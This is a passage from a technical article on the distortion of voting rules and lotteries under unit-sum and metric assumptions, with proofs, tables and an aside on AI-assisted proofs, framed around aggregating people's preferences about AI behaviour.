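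To prove the result in that form, let a be the best option, U the uniform pick, and W(D) and W(U) the expected welfare of D and U.

1. Draw k options from D. A voter who likes at least one of them as much as a gets at least as much utility from the k draws combined as from a alone. Any other voter prefers a to all k draws, and the combined draws fall short of a by at most 1 for that voter, because no utility exceeds 1.
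2. By stability, the average number of voters who prefer a to all k draws is at most n/(k + 1), which is less than n/k. The k draws therefore have a combined expected welfare of at least W(a) − n/k. Each draw contributes W(D), so k·W(D) ≥ W(a) − n/k.
3. Each voter's utilities add up to 1, so W(U) is n/m. This means that n/k equals (m/k)·W(U). With k = √m, the inequality becomes √m·W(D) + √m·W(U) ≥ W(a).
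4. The rule uses D or U with equal probability, so its expected welfare is half of W(D) + W(U), which is at least W(a)/(2√m).

The distortion is at most 2√m. A larger committee leaves fewer voters without an option they like, but gives each member a smaller chance of being the final choice. A committee of √m balances these two losses. Ebadian and colleagues point out that reducing the uniform half to a share of 0.0001 would still give distortion of order √m, although with a far larger constant.

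The upper bound of 2√m and the lower bound of √m/2 differ by a factor of four. With 100 options, the Stable Lottery Rule guarantees 5% of the best possible welfare, and picking uniformly at random guarantees 1%. For the ballots with ten groups, no rule can guarantee more than about 17%. These guarantees are weak in absolute terms, and they mainly reflect how much information a ranking leaves out.

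The proof assumes only that no utility is above 1 and that each voter's utilities add up to at least 1. Ebadian and colleagues call such utilities balanced. The bound therefore also covers unit-range utilities, where each voter's favourite is worth exactly 1, and approval utilities, where every option is worth either 1 or 0 and at least one is worth 1. Voters can have approval utilities even when they rank the options. For example, a project leader may rank budgets by how much money her project gets, although all that matters is whether the money is enough to finish it.

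The harmonic rule does worse on these classes, with distortion of order m^(2/3) log^(1/3) m for unit-range utilities. Step 1 of its proof fails there because a voter can value ten options at 1 each, so the option in tenth place may be worth 1 instead of at most 1/10. The harmonic rule's one advantage over the Stable Lottery Rule is that no voter can gain by misreporting a ranking.

Order √m is also the best possible guarantee for approval utilities, where each voter values an option at 1 or 0. Suppose each of n voters has a favourite that nobody else ranks first, and the voters form √n equal groups, each with its own shared second choice. Any lottery over the options gives at least one of these second choices a probability of at most 1/√n. If the voters in that group approve their top two options and everyone else approves only their favourite, the shared option is worth √n and every other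 option is worth at most 1. The lottery's expected welfare is then below 2, so the best option's welfare is at least √n/2 times as high. This ratio is of order √m because m is only slightly larger than n.

### The best lottery for one set of ballots

The bounds so far apply to the worst possible ballots. For the ballots actually cast, the linear program mentioned earlier finds the lottery with the lowest distortion. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the calculation by showing that, for any lottery, there is a worst case in which each voter values their top r options at 1/r each and the rest at 0. This holds because every unit-sum utility function that fits a ranking is a weighted average of the m functions of this form.

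For a lottery with distortion at most d, the best option's welfare minus d times the lottery's expected welfare can never be positive. This difference is a sum over voters, so each voter's worst r can be found separately. With S_i(r) for the total probability of voter i's top r options, the condition is

$$\sum_i \max_r \frac1r\Big(\mathbf 1[\,i\text{ ranks }a\text{ in the top }r\,]-d\,S_i(r)\Big)\le 0\quad\text{for every option }a$$

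Here the bold 1 equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The problem would be non-linear because the unknown d multiplies the unknown probabilities, but replacing each product d·p(x) with a single unknown q(x) makes it linear. The q values add up to d, so minimising their sum gives the lowest distortion, and dividing each by the sum recovers the lottery. With 1,000 voters and 60 options, this program finished in under 150 seconds on each instance, while the older program of Boutilier and colleagues did not finish within three hours on most of them.

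For the 100-person example, the best lottery gives A 32.0%, B 35.3% and C 32.7%, with a distortion of 1.83. Each option can be up to 1.83 times as good as this lottery, depending on people's utilities, so shifting probability towards one would allow another to be more than 1.83 times as good as the lottery.

*Computational Aspects of Distortion* also gives worst-case figures for small numbers of options. In the table, a score-based lottery picks each option with probability proportional to the points it earns from its positions in the rankings.

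| Options | Best fixed-choice scoring rule found | Random dictatorship | Harmonic scores, no uniform half | Best score-based lottery | No lottery can beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 2.16 | 1.99 | 1.87 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 8.33 | 3.00 | 2.35 | 2.19 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 11.42 | 4.00 | 2.68 | 2.47 | 2.30 |

With three options, the 100-person ballots are almost as hard as the hardest ones found by the search behind the last column. With five options, simple score-based lotteries are already close to the limit, and adding a uniform share equivalent to an extra 1/m points per ranking raises the harmonic figure from 2.68 to 3.17, although it improves the guarantee when there are many options. For a vote on four or five rules of conduct, these exact figures are a better guide than the orders of growth.

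Simplicity also matters to the people who have to accept the result. The Stable Lottery Rule relies on the minimax theorem, which is hard to explain to voters. *Explainable and Efficient Randomized Voting Rules* argues for adding one simple random step to a familiar procedure, such as giving each option points and then choosing one with probability proportional to its points. In its experiments on synthetic data, such lotteries almost always did better than deterministic rules, and usually better than choosing an option uniformly at random, even where their worst-case guarantees were no stronger.

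### How much can the unit-sum assumption bear?

The proof for the Stable Lottery Rule gives a weaker guarantee when people have unequal stakes in a decision, as they usually do. Suppose each voter's utilities add up to somewhere between 1 and t, instead of exactly 1. A voter who prefers a to all k draws can now lose up to t, while the uniform pick still gives everyone an expected utility of at least 1/m. Committees of √(tm) options balance the two losses, and the guarantee becomes 2√(tm). With 100 options, a fourfold difference in stakes weakens the guarantee from a factor of 20 to 40. A 25-fold difference weakens it to 100, which is no better than a uniform pick. The guarantee is therefore still useful when stakes differ modestly, but not when a few people's safety depends on the decision.

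Adding a duplicate can change which option is best, because it changes normalised utilities. Suppose 52 people value x at 0.6 and y at 0.4, and 48 people value x at 0.4 and y at 0.6. Then x has a welfare of 50.4 and y has 49.6. Now suppose we add a reworded copy of x that everyone values exactly as much as x. After normalisation, the 52 value x at 0.375 and y at 0.25, and the 48 value x at 0.286 and y at 0.429. The welfare of x is now 33.2 and that of y is 33.6, so y is best. The people who prefer x have to split their one unit of utility between two versions of it, so each version gets a smaller share.

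Copies also increase m, which raises the bounds. If a developer lists 100 phrasings of each of four answers, m rises from 4 to 400 and the guarantee of 2√m weakens from 4 to 40. The developer should therefore merge near-duplicates before holding a vote over responses, or hold the vote over the four underlying answers.

Aziz defends the assumption by comparing it to giving everyone one vote. This defence works best if giving each person the same unit is a decision about how much they should count, rather than a claim that they have equal stakes. The developer chooses to treat the people consulted equally, as an election does, and the guarantee applies to welfare measured in those equal shares. This is reasonable for a rule that affects everyone in much the same way, such as how bluntly an assistant corrects mistakes. It is harder to accept for how an assistant discusses a disability, which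 matters far more to the people who have it. Weighted votes could reflect this difference, but somebody would have to choose the weights, because the rankings do not supply them.

Another option is to maximise Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the voters' expected utilities, which does not require a common scale. Multiplying one voter's utilities by 1,000 raises the Nash welfare of every lottery by the same factor, so the ratio between any two lotteries stays the same. Ebadian and colleagues prove that, for m options, rankings alone are enough to find a lottery whose Nash welfare is within a factor of 2(1 + ln 2m) of the best, without normalising utilities. That factor is about 12.6 for 100 options, and no rule can improve on order log m. But maximising Nash welfare is a different goal from maximising total utility. Nash welfare is zero if even one voter has an expected utility of zero,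 so it favours lotteries that give everybody something over those with the highest total.

### Asking for a little more than a ranking

Most of these losses come from not knowing how strongly people feel, so even rough information about strength helps. In *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting*, Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris (2026) replace rankings with a ballot on which voters sort options using value thresholds. With 100 options and one threshold, the ballot could ask voters which options they would give at least ten points if they had 100 points to divide among them all.

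With probability 1/2 the rule picks x, the option that the most voters name, and otherwise it picks uniformly at random. An option is worth between 0.1 and 1 to a voter who names it and less than 0.1 to a voter who doesn't. The best option's welfare is therefore at most the number of voters who name it plus 0.1n. At least as many voters name x, and W(x) is at least a tenth of their number, so the best welfare is at most 10·W(x) + 0.1n. The uniform pick U has an expected welfare of n/100, so this bound equals 10·(W(x) + W(U)). The rule's expected welfare is half of W(x) + W(U), so the distortion is at most 20.

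That is the same guarantee the Stable Lottery Rule obtains from full rankings. With t thresholds, Latifian and colleagues prove bounds of 2m^(1/(t+1)) for lotteries and 2(2m)^(1/t) for fixed choices. These have the best possible order of growth when the rule picks a single option. For 100 options they give:

| Thresholds | Lottery: distortion at most | Fixed choice: distortion at most |
|---|---|---|
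| 1 | 20 | 400 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 28.3 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 11.7 |
| 7 | 3.6 | 4.3 |

The advantage of randomising shrinks quickly as voters give more detailed answers. With seven thresholds, a developer loses little by choosing an option without a random draw. The bounds still rely on the unit-sum assumption, and voters must judge each option against their total value for the whole list, which is difficult when the list is long.

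Another approach keeps the rankings and also asks each voter for a few numerical utilities. Anshelevich and colleagues report results by Georgios Amanatidis and colleagues showing that, for fixed-choice rules, one number per voter reduces the distortion from order m² to order m, which is the best possible with one number. About log m numbers per voter reduce it to order √m, and about log² m reduce it to a constant that does not grow with the number of options. Ebadian and colleagues add that a constant can also be reached by asking each voter about log² m comparison questions, such as whether they value one option at least twice as much as another.

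The results for numerical answers need no normalisation. They avoid the impossibility result, that no rule can improve on a uniform pick, because the numbers bring in the shared scale that rankings lack. If one person's 0.9 means something different from another's, the guarantee covers the sum of the reported numbers, not the sum of what people feel. A developer using this method has to trust that people use the scale in the same way, instead of relying on the unit-sum assumption.

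According to Ebadian and colleagues, Debmalya Mandal and colleagues found that with m options, a fixed-choice rule needs about m/d bits of information from each voter to achieve distortion d, while a randomised rule needs only about m/d³, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 options and a target distortion of 5, that is roughly 200 bits against 8. A full ranking of 1,000 options takes about 8,500 bits but reveals relatively little about welfare. Bits don't measure the effort of answering, though. Someone may find it easier to rank ten responses than to say whether one of them deserves a tenth of the total value, even though the ranking carries more information.

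## How much does it help to assume that similar people value alike?

Under the unit-sum assumption, every guarantee weakens as the number of options grows. Under the metric assumption, a lottery based on rankings alone can keep the expected total distance between people and the chosen option below 2.13 times the minimum, however many options there are. Adding a reworded copy of an option doesn't change any existing distances or weaken the guarantee.

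The gain comes from the triangle inequality, which implies that someone who wants nearly the same things as you can't strongly oppose an option you like.

### What a preference shows about cost

The inequality also turns every preference into information about cost. Let D be the distance between options x and y. A voter who prefers x to y is at least as close to x as to y, and the voter's distances to x and y add up to at least D. So y costs that voter at least D/2, however weak the preference is. If a share s of voters prefer x to y, this limits how much worse x can be:

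1. The average cost of y is at least sD/2.
2. Voters who prefer x pay no more for x than for y, and the others pay at most D more. The average cost of x therefore exceeds that of y by at most (1 − s)D.
3. Dividing the second bound by the first, x costs at most 1 + 2(1 − s)/s = 2/s − 1 times as much as y.

A Condorcet winner, which a majority prefers to each rival, therefore has a distortion of at most 3. In the 100-person example, B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35, so B's cost is at most 2.33 times the minimum. For the same ballots, the factor is 4 for always choosing A and 2.73 for always choosing C. B therefore has the best guarantee of the three here, although it had the worst under the unit-sum assumption.

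In the coin-toss example, half the voters prefer a and half prefer b, and either option could be 3 times as bad as the other. If a lottery picks a with probability p, the expected factor is 3 − 2p when a is the better option and 1 + 2p when b is. A fair coin makes both equal to 2, and any other lottery does worse in one of the two cases. So no rule can guarantee a factor below 3 with a fixed choice, or below 2 with a lottery.

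Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah showed in 2020 that a fixed choice with distortion of at most 3 always exists, even without a Condorcet winner. Finding the best limit for lotteries has taken longer.

### Random dictatorship

To bound the cost of random dictatorship, let o be the best option, the one with the lowest total cost. Suppose the rule draws voter i, whose favourite is t. For any voter j,

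$$d(j,t)\;\le\;d(j,o)+d(o,i)+d(i,t)\;\le\;d(j,o)+2\,d(i,o)$$

The first step goes from j to t by way of o and i. The second holds because i likes t at least as much as o. Averaged over all i and j, both d(j,o) and d(i,o) equal the average cost of o, so the right-hand side is 3 times that cost and the distortion is at most 3. With probability 1/n, i and j are the same person, and the cost is then at most d(i,o) instead of 3d(i,o), which improves the bound to 3 − 2/n. According to *Distortion in Online Voting*, Elliot Anshelevich and John Postl first proved this result.

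The bound is tight, but one of the cases that reach it is harmless. Suppose options a and b are 1 apart, 99 voters are at a, and one voter is halfway between them and votes for b. Random dictatorship picks a 99% of the time. Its expected cost is 0.0149 and the cost of a is 0.005, a factor of 2.98. The factor is large only because the best option has a cost close to zero. For the same reason, a factor of 2 in cost is not comparable with a factor of 2 in welfare.

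In a second, more serious case, a hundred voters each have a different favourite, and all of them rank o second. Each voter is at distance 1 from both o and their own favourite, and at distance 3 from every other option. The average distance from the voters is 1 for o and 2.98 for each favourite. Random dictatorship never picks the compromise o, and neither does any other rule that always picks some voter's first choice.

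Randomising greatly reduces distortion when a rule uses only people's first choices. Kempe (2019), in *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, shows that a fixed choice among m options then has a distortion of at least 2m − 1, while the best lottery achieves 3 − 2/m. With ten options, that is at least 19 for the fixed choice and 2.8 for the lottery.

### How much of the ranking a rule needs

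Rules that use only head-to-head vote shares have more information than rules that use only first choices, but they don't get below 3 either. Suppose there are 101 options. Half the voters rank one option, o, first and the other half rank it last, and within each half every order of the remaining 100 options is equally common. Every pair of options then splits the voters 50 to 50, so the vote shares don't distinguish o from the rest. Such a rule must give some option a probability of 1/101 or less, and that option could be o.

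Now suppose the voters who rank o first are located at o, at distance 2 from every other option, and the voters who rank o last are at distance 1 from every option. The average cost is 0.5 for o and 1.5 for each other option, so the rule's expected cost is about 3 times the minimum.

Votes within sets of three distinguish o from the rest, because in any such set that includes o, half the voters put o first and a quarter put each of the others first. The stable 2-lottery uses these votes and gives o a probability of about 50%, which lowers the factor to 2.

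Researchers have now worked out the lowest possible distortion for several kinds of information:

| Information available to the rule | Lowest possible distortion |
|---|---|
| The winner of each head-to-head vote, without the shares | 4 |
| The vote shares for each pair | 3 |
| First choices only, with m options | 3 − 2/m |
| How voters order each set of three | 7/3 (about 2.33) |
| How voters order each set of four | 11/5 (2.2) |
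| Full rankings | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

*Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) lists the figures for pairs and triples, and Cai and colleagues give the figure for sets of four. Sets of four come within 0.1 of what full rankings allow, so on this measure a developer would gain little by asking people to rank twenty responses at once.

A voting rule needs only a little randomness to bring distortion below 3. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) proves that an equal-chance draw from a fixed-length list of options, which may include repeats, is enough, though it doesn't specify how far below 3 the distortion falls.

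### The worst places to put the voters

In 2022 Moses Charikar and Prasanna Ramakrishnan showed that a rule's distortion can be calculated by checking only what they call biased metrics, a family much smaller than the full set of arrangements of voters and options that fit the ballots.

Let ρ(b) be the distance from the best option o to an option b, so ρ(o) = 0. For fixed distances, the worst arrangement puts each voter as close to o as the voter's ranking allows, and puts the other options as far from the voters as possible compared with o.

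The ranking limits how close a voter can be to o. Suppose a voter v prefers c to c′, although c is farther from o. By the triangle inequality, ρ(c) ≤ d(v,o) + d(v,c). Since v prefers c, d(v,c) is at most d(v,c′), which in turn is at most d(v,o) + ρ(c′). The voter's distance to o is therefore at least half of ρ(c) − ρ(c′). The biased metric sets it equal to the largest such value:

$$d(v,o)=\tfrac12\max_{c\ \text{ranked at or above}\ c'}\big(\rho(c)-\rho(c')\big)$$

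The ranking also limits how much more b can cost than o. Option b costs v no more than any option c that v ranks lower, and c costs v at most ρ(c) more than o. So the extra cost of b is the smallest ρ among b and the options below it:

$$d(v,b)-d(v,o)=\min_{c\ \text{ranked at or below}\ b}\rho(c)$$

In the 100-person example, suppose A is the best option and B and C are both 1 away from it. The 40 people who rank A first are at A, and the other 60 are 0.5 away from it. The average cost is 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, which gives the factor of 2.33 for always choosing B.

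These formulas give a bound on distortion that can be checked separately at each distance. For a distance t, an option is near if it is within t of o, and far otherwise. Let ℓ be the probability that an option drawn from the lottery is far and that a random voter ranks it below every near option. Let r be the share of voters who rank some option above another that is more than t closer to o. Adding up ℓ over all distances t gives the lottery's extra cost over o, and adding up r gives twice the cost of o. So if ℓ is at most γr at every distance, the distortion is at most 1 + 2γ.

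### Why maximal lotteries stop at 3

Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* that maximal lotteries, which no option beats head to head, also have distortion 3. Frank (2026) gives a short version of the argument in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*. Let F be the probability that the lottery gives to far options, and let q be the share of voters who rank some far option above o. Every such voter counts towards r, so q is at most r.

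1. Every option in a maximal lottery breaks even against the whole lottery. The near options' wins and losses against each other cancel out, so as a group they also break even against the far ones. A random voter therefore ranks a far draw below a near draw half the time, and below every near option no more often than that. This makes ℓ at most F/2. If the lottery contains only far options, the same bound holds because o beats the lottery at most half the time.
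2. A far draw beats o with probability at most q. A near draw beats o with probability at most 1/2 + q, because a voter who prefers it to o must either prefer it to a far draw or prefer that far draw to o.
3. The lottery as a whole beats o at least half the time, so 1/2 ≤ Fq + (1 − F)(1/2 + q). This simplifies to F/2 ≤ q.

So ℓ is at most r and also at most 1/2. The first bound gives γ = 1 and a distortion of 3. Because of the second bound, the lottery does better than that when r is above 1/2. If r is close to 1, ℓ is at most about half of r. The bad cases are those where r is at most 1/2, meaning that at least half the voters roughly agree on which options are close to o.

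### Two rules with different weaknesses

For years nobody found a rule with distortion below 3. Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Kangning Wang and Hongxun Wu did so in 2023 by combining two rules that fail on different ballots. When a maximal lottery's distortion comes close to 3, nearly half the voters are tightly clustered around the best option. If far more than half of all voters prefer x to y, some voter in that cluster does too, so x can't be much farther from the best option than y. Large majorities are therefore reliable in the cases where maximal lotteries do badly.

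The second rule, RaDiUS, uses those majorities to draw up a shortlist, then chooses a random voter's favourite from it. The shortlist, called the weighted uncovered set, leaves out an option that loses heavily to a rival, unless that option beats a third option that in turn beats the rival, both by large enough majorities. A suitable mixture of RaDiUS and a maximal lottery has a distortion of 2.753.

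That record lasted until August 2026, when Frank and Ye (2026), in *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*, independently replaced RaDiUS with a simpler rule. Each option starts with a score equal to its share of first choices. All voters then continuously reduce the score of their least favourite remaining option at the same rate, and an option drops out when its score reaches zero. The total score falls from 1 to 0 over one unit of time. David Kempe and Fatih Erdem Kizilkaya had designed this process to pick a single winner, the last option remaining. Ye's veto lottery instead gives each option a probability proportional to its average score over the process.

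In the 100-person example, the scores start at 0.40 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.35 for C. The 60 people who rank A last reduce its score, and the other 40 reduce C's, so A drops out after two thirds of the time. C drops out soon afterwards, leaving only B. The veto lottery gives A 26.7%, B 43.4% and C 30.0%.

For far options, the veto lottery's ℓ is at most r²:

1. Let j be a far option that still has a positive score. A voter who ranks every near option above j has a far option as their least favourite among those remaining. The share of such voters is therefore no larger than the rate at which the far options' combined score z is falling.
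2. The probability of an option is twice its score added up over time. So ℓ is at most twice the sum over time of z multiplied by its rate of fall, which equals the square of its starting value.
3. That starting value is the share of voters whose first choice is far. These voters all rank a far option above o, so the share is at most r.

An equal mixture of the two rules has ℓ at most (r² + min(r, 1/2))/2, which never exceeds 3r/4, so γ is 3/4 and the distortion is 2.5. The 3r/4 bound holds for small r because most voters agree on which options are bad and veto them, and for large r because of the maximal lottery's limit of 1/2. Ye also proves that reweighting the two rules, or the stages of the veto process, cannot bring the distortion below 2.5, even if the weights depend on the ballots.

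### One lottery instead of a mixture

Later results replace the mixture with a single stable lottery. Cai and colleagues prove that stable k-lotteries have a distortion of exactly

$$1+2\lambda_k,\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{1+(k-1)(k+1)^{-1/(k-1)}}{k}$$

with λ₁ = 1. The distortion is 3 for k = 1, the maximal lottery, and 7/3 for k = 2 and k = 3. It then rises, to 2.38 for k = 4 and 2.58 for k = 10, and approaches 3 as the lottery approaches random dictatorship.

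The proof examines one voter at a time. A voter's extra distance is their expected distance to the lottery's winner minus their distance to o, and their allowance is λ times twice their distance to o. If no voter's extra distance exceeded their allowance, averaging over voters would give the distortion bound. But a voter located at o has an allowance of 0 and can still have extra distance. In the election with 101 options, the stable 2-lottery picks o with a probability of about 1/2. Voters at o are 2 away from every other option, so their extra distance is about 1 and their allowance is 0. The other voters are 1 away from every option, so their extra distance is 0 and their allowance is 4/3.

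To move some of this allowance between voters, Cai and colleagues assign each option a number, called its potential, that increases with its distance from o. They compare one draw from the lottery with the voter's favourite of k + 1 draws. By stationarity, the two have the same distribution when averaged over all voters. Adding the expected difference in potential to each voter's side of the inequality therefore changes nothing on average, so it is enough to prove the changed inequality for each voter.

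Here o has a potential of 0 and the other options have 8/3. A single draw gives an option other than o with probability 1/2. For a voter at o, the favourite of three draws is another option only if all three draws are, which has probability 1/8. The expected potential falls by 3/8 × 8/3 = 1, which cancels the extra cost of 1. For a voter who ranks o last, the favourite of three draws is another option with probability 7/8, so the expected potential rises by 1. The extra cost for this voter is 0, so the total is 1, which is within the allowance of 4/3. The inequality therefore holds for both kinds of voter.

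Voters who rank o above everything in the lottery can raise the distortion most, because they can be located at o, where they add to the lottery's cost but not to o's. A stable k-lottery limits their share to 1/(k + 1), which favours a large k. But a lottery with a large k hardly responds to the lower part of people's rankings. Mixing small and large values of k helps with both problems. Shah's lottery with a random number of draws, chosen from 1, 2, 9 and 10, reached a distortion of 2.1441 in August 2026. No choice of probabilities for the number of draws gets below 2.136. Cai and colleagues credit Shah with a sharper upper bound of about 2.136, which almost closes the gap.

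In September, Cai and colleagues reached 2.1248 by optimising the activation function, which sets how much each part of a ranking counts. They built three difficult families of elections, worked out what each requires of the function, and chose one that fits. This function rises steeply near the top of the ranking, as the danger from voters at o would suggest. No activation function can get below 2.1232, so going lower needs a different kind of rule.

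Charikar and Ramakrishnan also proved that no randomised rule can guarantee a factor below 2.1126. Researchers had previously conjectured that some rule could match the coin's factor of 2. According to MathWorld's *Metric Voting Distortion*, the bound is exact for three options, and the best value for four or more is unknown. Cai and colleagues doubt that an ordinary rule would match the limit exactly, because they consider the election used to prove it so unnatural. The remaining gap of about 0.012 has little practical importance.

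### Proofs found with AI models

The August and September results are preprints, and AI models contributed to most of them. Frank reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, suggested the equal mixture of the veto lottery and a maximal lottery after a long discussion of another approach. Shah obtained all his proofs by guiding the same model, and checked them himself. Cai and colleagues attribute the main ideas of their analysis, including the voter-by-voter argument and the potential, to GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra. Their first version gave 2.13713, and GPT-6 Astra later found bounds showing that the best possible activation function gives about 2.12466. They publish that argument separately, as an AI-generated proof without human authorship. An accompanying version for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, confirms the figure to within 0.00001.

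How easily people can check the proofs matters more than how they were found. The proof of 2.5 fits on a page and uses two facts from the 2023 paper. The proof of 7/3 is longer but can be checked by hand. The figures 2.1441 and 2.1248 also depend on computer checks of many inequalities, so anyone relying on the second decimal place has to trust those programs or rerun them. For someone choosing a rule, 7/3 from a stable 2-lottery is the more useful result, because the rule needs only votes on sets of three and the proof doesn't depend on a computer.

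### Ordinary ballots

A worst-case bound describes the hardest ballots, and real ones are usually easier. The biased metrics give the exact worst factor for the 100-person example:

| Lottery | A | B | C | Worst factor for these ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.33 |
| Random dictatorship | 40% | 25% | 35% | 2.25 |
| Half maximal, half veto | 13.3% | 71.7% | 15.0% | 2.16 |
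| Stable 2-lottery | 20% | 70% | 10% | 2.12 |
| Uniform pick | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.11 |
| Veto lottery | 26.7% | 43.4% | 30.0% | 1.98 |
| Best possible lottery | 27.6% | 42.2% | 30.2% | 1.96 |

The rules rank differently here than they do by their general guarantees. The veto lottery on its own has a general guarantee of only 3, but here it is almost the best possible. A uniform pick has no finite guarantee, because one option could be extremely far from everyone, but here it beats the half-and-half mixture.

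Frank and Lederer's *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* gives a linear program that calculates the metric distortion of any lottery on a given set of ballots. In large-scale simulations using this program, some long-established rules performed only slightly worse on average than rules designed to minimise distortion. Simulated ballots depend on the model that generates them, so the result may not carry over to people's judgements of AI behaviour. Still, it suggests that the differences between 2.5, 2.33 and 2.12 matter less for choosing a rule than whether it is easy to explain and how it treats minorities. A developer who already has the ballots can instead compute the lottery with the lowest worst-case distortion for those ballots.

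## What goes wrong when people's values are not similar in this way?

The guarantees of 3, 7/3 and 2.12 hold only if each person's dissatisfaction with a policy is their distance from it in one shared space. A developer who has only rankings can't check this, because every set of rankings is consistent with some set of distances.

### Why rankings cannot reveal the failure

The metric assumption implies a condition on the costs alone, which Kempe uses. For any voters v and w and any options x and y,

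$$d(v,x)\;\le\;d(v,y)+d(w,y)+d(w,x)$$

This is the triangle inequality applied to the route from v to x via y and w. Conversely, any costs that always satisfy the condition fit some metric, because shortest routes can supply the missing distances between voters and between options. Moving one term to the left gives a more intuitive version, in which one person's extra cost for x over y is never more than any other person's total cost for x and y.

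Any rankings a developer collects, even a million full of cycles, are consistent with the metric assumption. We can show this by giving every voter costs between 1 and 3, lower for the options they rank higher. With three options, the costs could be 1, 2 and 3. The left-hand side of the condition is then at most 3 and the right-hand side is at least 3, so the condition always holds. Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021), in *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information*, credit the general result to Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl and extend it to voters who answer only some of the comparisons.

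Knowing the strength of people's preferences would not be enough either. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the formula 3 − 2u turns them into distances between 1 and 3, which always fit a metric. No option can then be more than three times as far from people as another, so every voting rule meets a guarantee of 3. The metric assumption therefore restricts people's values only if a distance of 0 has a fixed meaning, such as "exactly what this person wants".

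### Costs that grow faster than distance

The assumption can fail if people mind large departures from their views disproportionately, a possibility Gkatzelis and colleagues mention for the siting of public facilities. If cost is the square of distance, two steps of length 1 have a total cost of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single step of length 2 has a cost of 4. The triangle inequality then fails, but only by a factor of 2.

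Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021), in *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting*, study costs that satisfy a relaxed triangle inequality with a factor ρ of at least 1:

$$d(x,z)\;\le\;\rho\,\big(d(x,y)+d(y,z)\big)$$

With ρ = 1 this is the ordinary triangle inequality. Squared distances satisfy it with ρ = 2, because (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²).

Random dictatorship keeps a guarantee under the relaxed inequality. Let o be the best option, and suppose the rule draws voter i, whose favourite is t. For any voter j:

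1. The route from j to t by way of o gives d(j,t) ≤ ρ·d(j,o) + ρ·d(o,t).
2. The route from o to t by way of i gives d(o,t) ≤ ρ·(d(i,o) + d(i,t)), which is at most 2ρ·d(i,o), because i likes t at least as much as o.
3. Together these give d(j,t) ≤ ρ·d(j,o) + 2ρ²·d(i,o). Averaged over all i and j, the right-hand side is ρ + 2ρ² times the average cost of o.

The distortion is therefore at most ρ + 2ρ², which is 3 for an ordinary metric and 10 for ρ = 2. For squared distances, a direct calculation lowers the bound from 10 to 9. If j is at distance a from o and i is at distance b, then j is at most a + 2b from t, so the squared distance from j to t is at most a² + 4ab + 4b². The average of ab is the square of the mean distance to o, which is at most the mean squared distance. The three terms therefore add up to at most 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 times the cost of o.

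Fixed choices also get worse. Suppose voters split evenly between options a and b, and a rule picks b. The supporters of b may be indifferent, with a cost of 1 for each option, while the supporters of a are almost exactly at a. The relaxed inequality then allows a cost of about ρ between the two groups, and so a cost of about ρ(ρ + 1) between the supporters of a and option b. The average cost is about 1/2 for a and (ρ² + ρ + 1)/2 for b, so Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that no fixed-choice rule can guarantee a factor below ρ² + ρ + 1. A lottery must give one of the two options a probability of at least 1/2, so its worst-case factor on the same ballots is at least (ρ² + ρ + 2)/2.

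| ρ | Fixed choice: at least | Any lottery: at least | Random dictatorship: at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 4.75 | 2.9 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 13 | 7 | 21 |
| 10 | 111 | 56 | 210 |

The figures in the row for ρ = 2 cover every kind of cost with that value of ρ. For squared distances on a line, the same two-option ballots give a fixed choice a worst-case factor of 5.83 instead of 7. This worst case occurs when the supporters of a are slightly beyond a, on the side away from b.

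None of these bounds depends on the number of voters or options, so a moderate departure from the metric assumption causes a moderate loss. But if costs grew exponentially with distance, ρ would increase without limit as people's positions spread out.

### A compromise that almost nobody values

Suppose 101 people choose how an AI system should treat a disputed question, and the options are two opposed positions, A and B, and a vague statement between them, X. Fifty people rank A over X over B, fifty rank B over X over A, and one ranks X over A over B. X beats each of the others by 51 to 50, so the maximal lottery picks X for certain. If each person's dissatisfaction with an option can be treated as their distance from it, total dissatisfaction with X is at most 2.96 times the total for the best option.

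Under the unit-sum assumption, the fifty supporters of A may value A at 1 and the other two options at 0, and the fifty supporters of B may value only B. The remaining person may value each option at 1/3. X then has a welfare of 1/3 and A has 50 1/3, which is 151 times as much. This ratio grows with the number of people, reaching 1,501 with 500 supporters on each side and one person in the middle.

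In a metric space, each of the fifty voters who ranked X above A is at least half as far from A as X is, so A can't be close to everyone. Under unit-sum utilities, their votes imply only that X is worth at least as much to them as A, and both may be worth nothing to them.

Lotteries that give more weight to first choices do much better on these ballots:

| Rule | A | X | B | Worst factor in cost, if a metric holds | Worst factor in welfare, unit-sum |
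|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.96 | 151 |
| Stable 2-lottery | 51.5% | 0% | 48.5% | 2.02 | 2.04 |
| Random dictatorship | 49.5% | 1.0% | 49.5% | 2.01 | 2.02 |
| Uniform pick | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.32 | 2.00 |

The stable 2-lottery has the same weakness, but only when there are at least four options. Suppose three equal groups have favourites A, B and C, and everyone ranks X second. Two thirds of voters prefer X to each rival, which is enough for the stable 2-lottery to pick X for certain. If voters and options lie in a metric space, X's total distance from voters is at most twice that of the best option. But under unit-sum utilities, voters may value only their favourites, which makes X worth nothing to anyone. The same happens to stable k-lotteries with larger k when k + 1 equal groups share a second choice.

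### Gains, losses and unequal stakes

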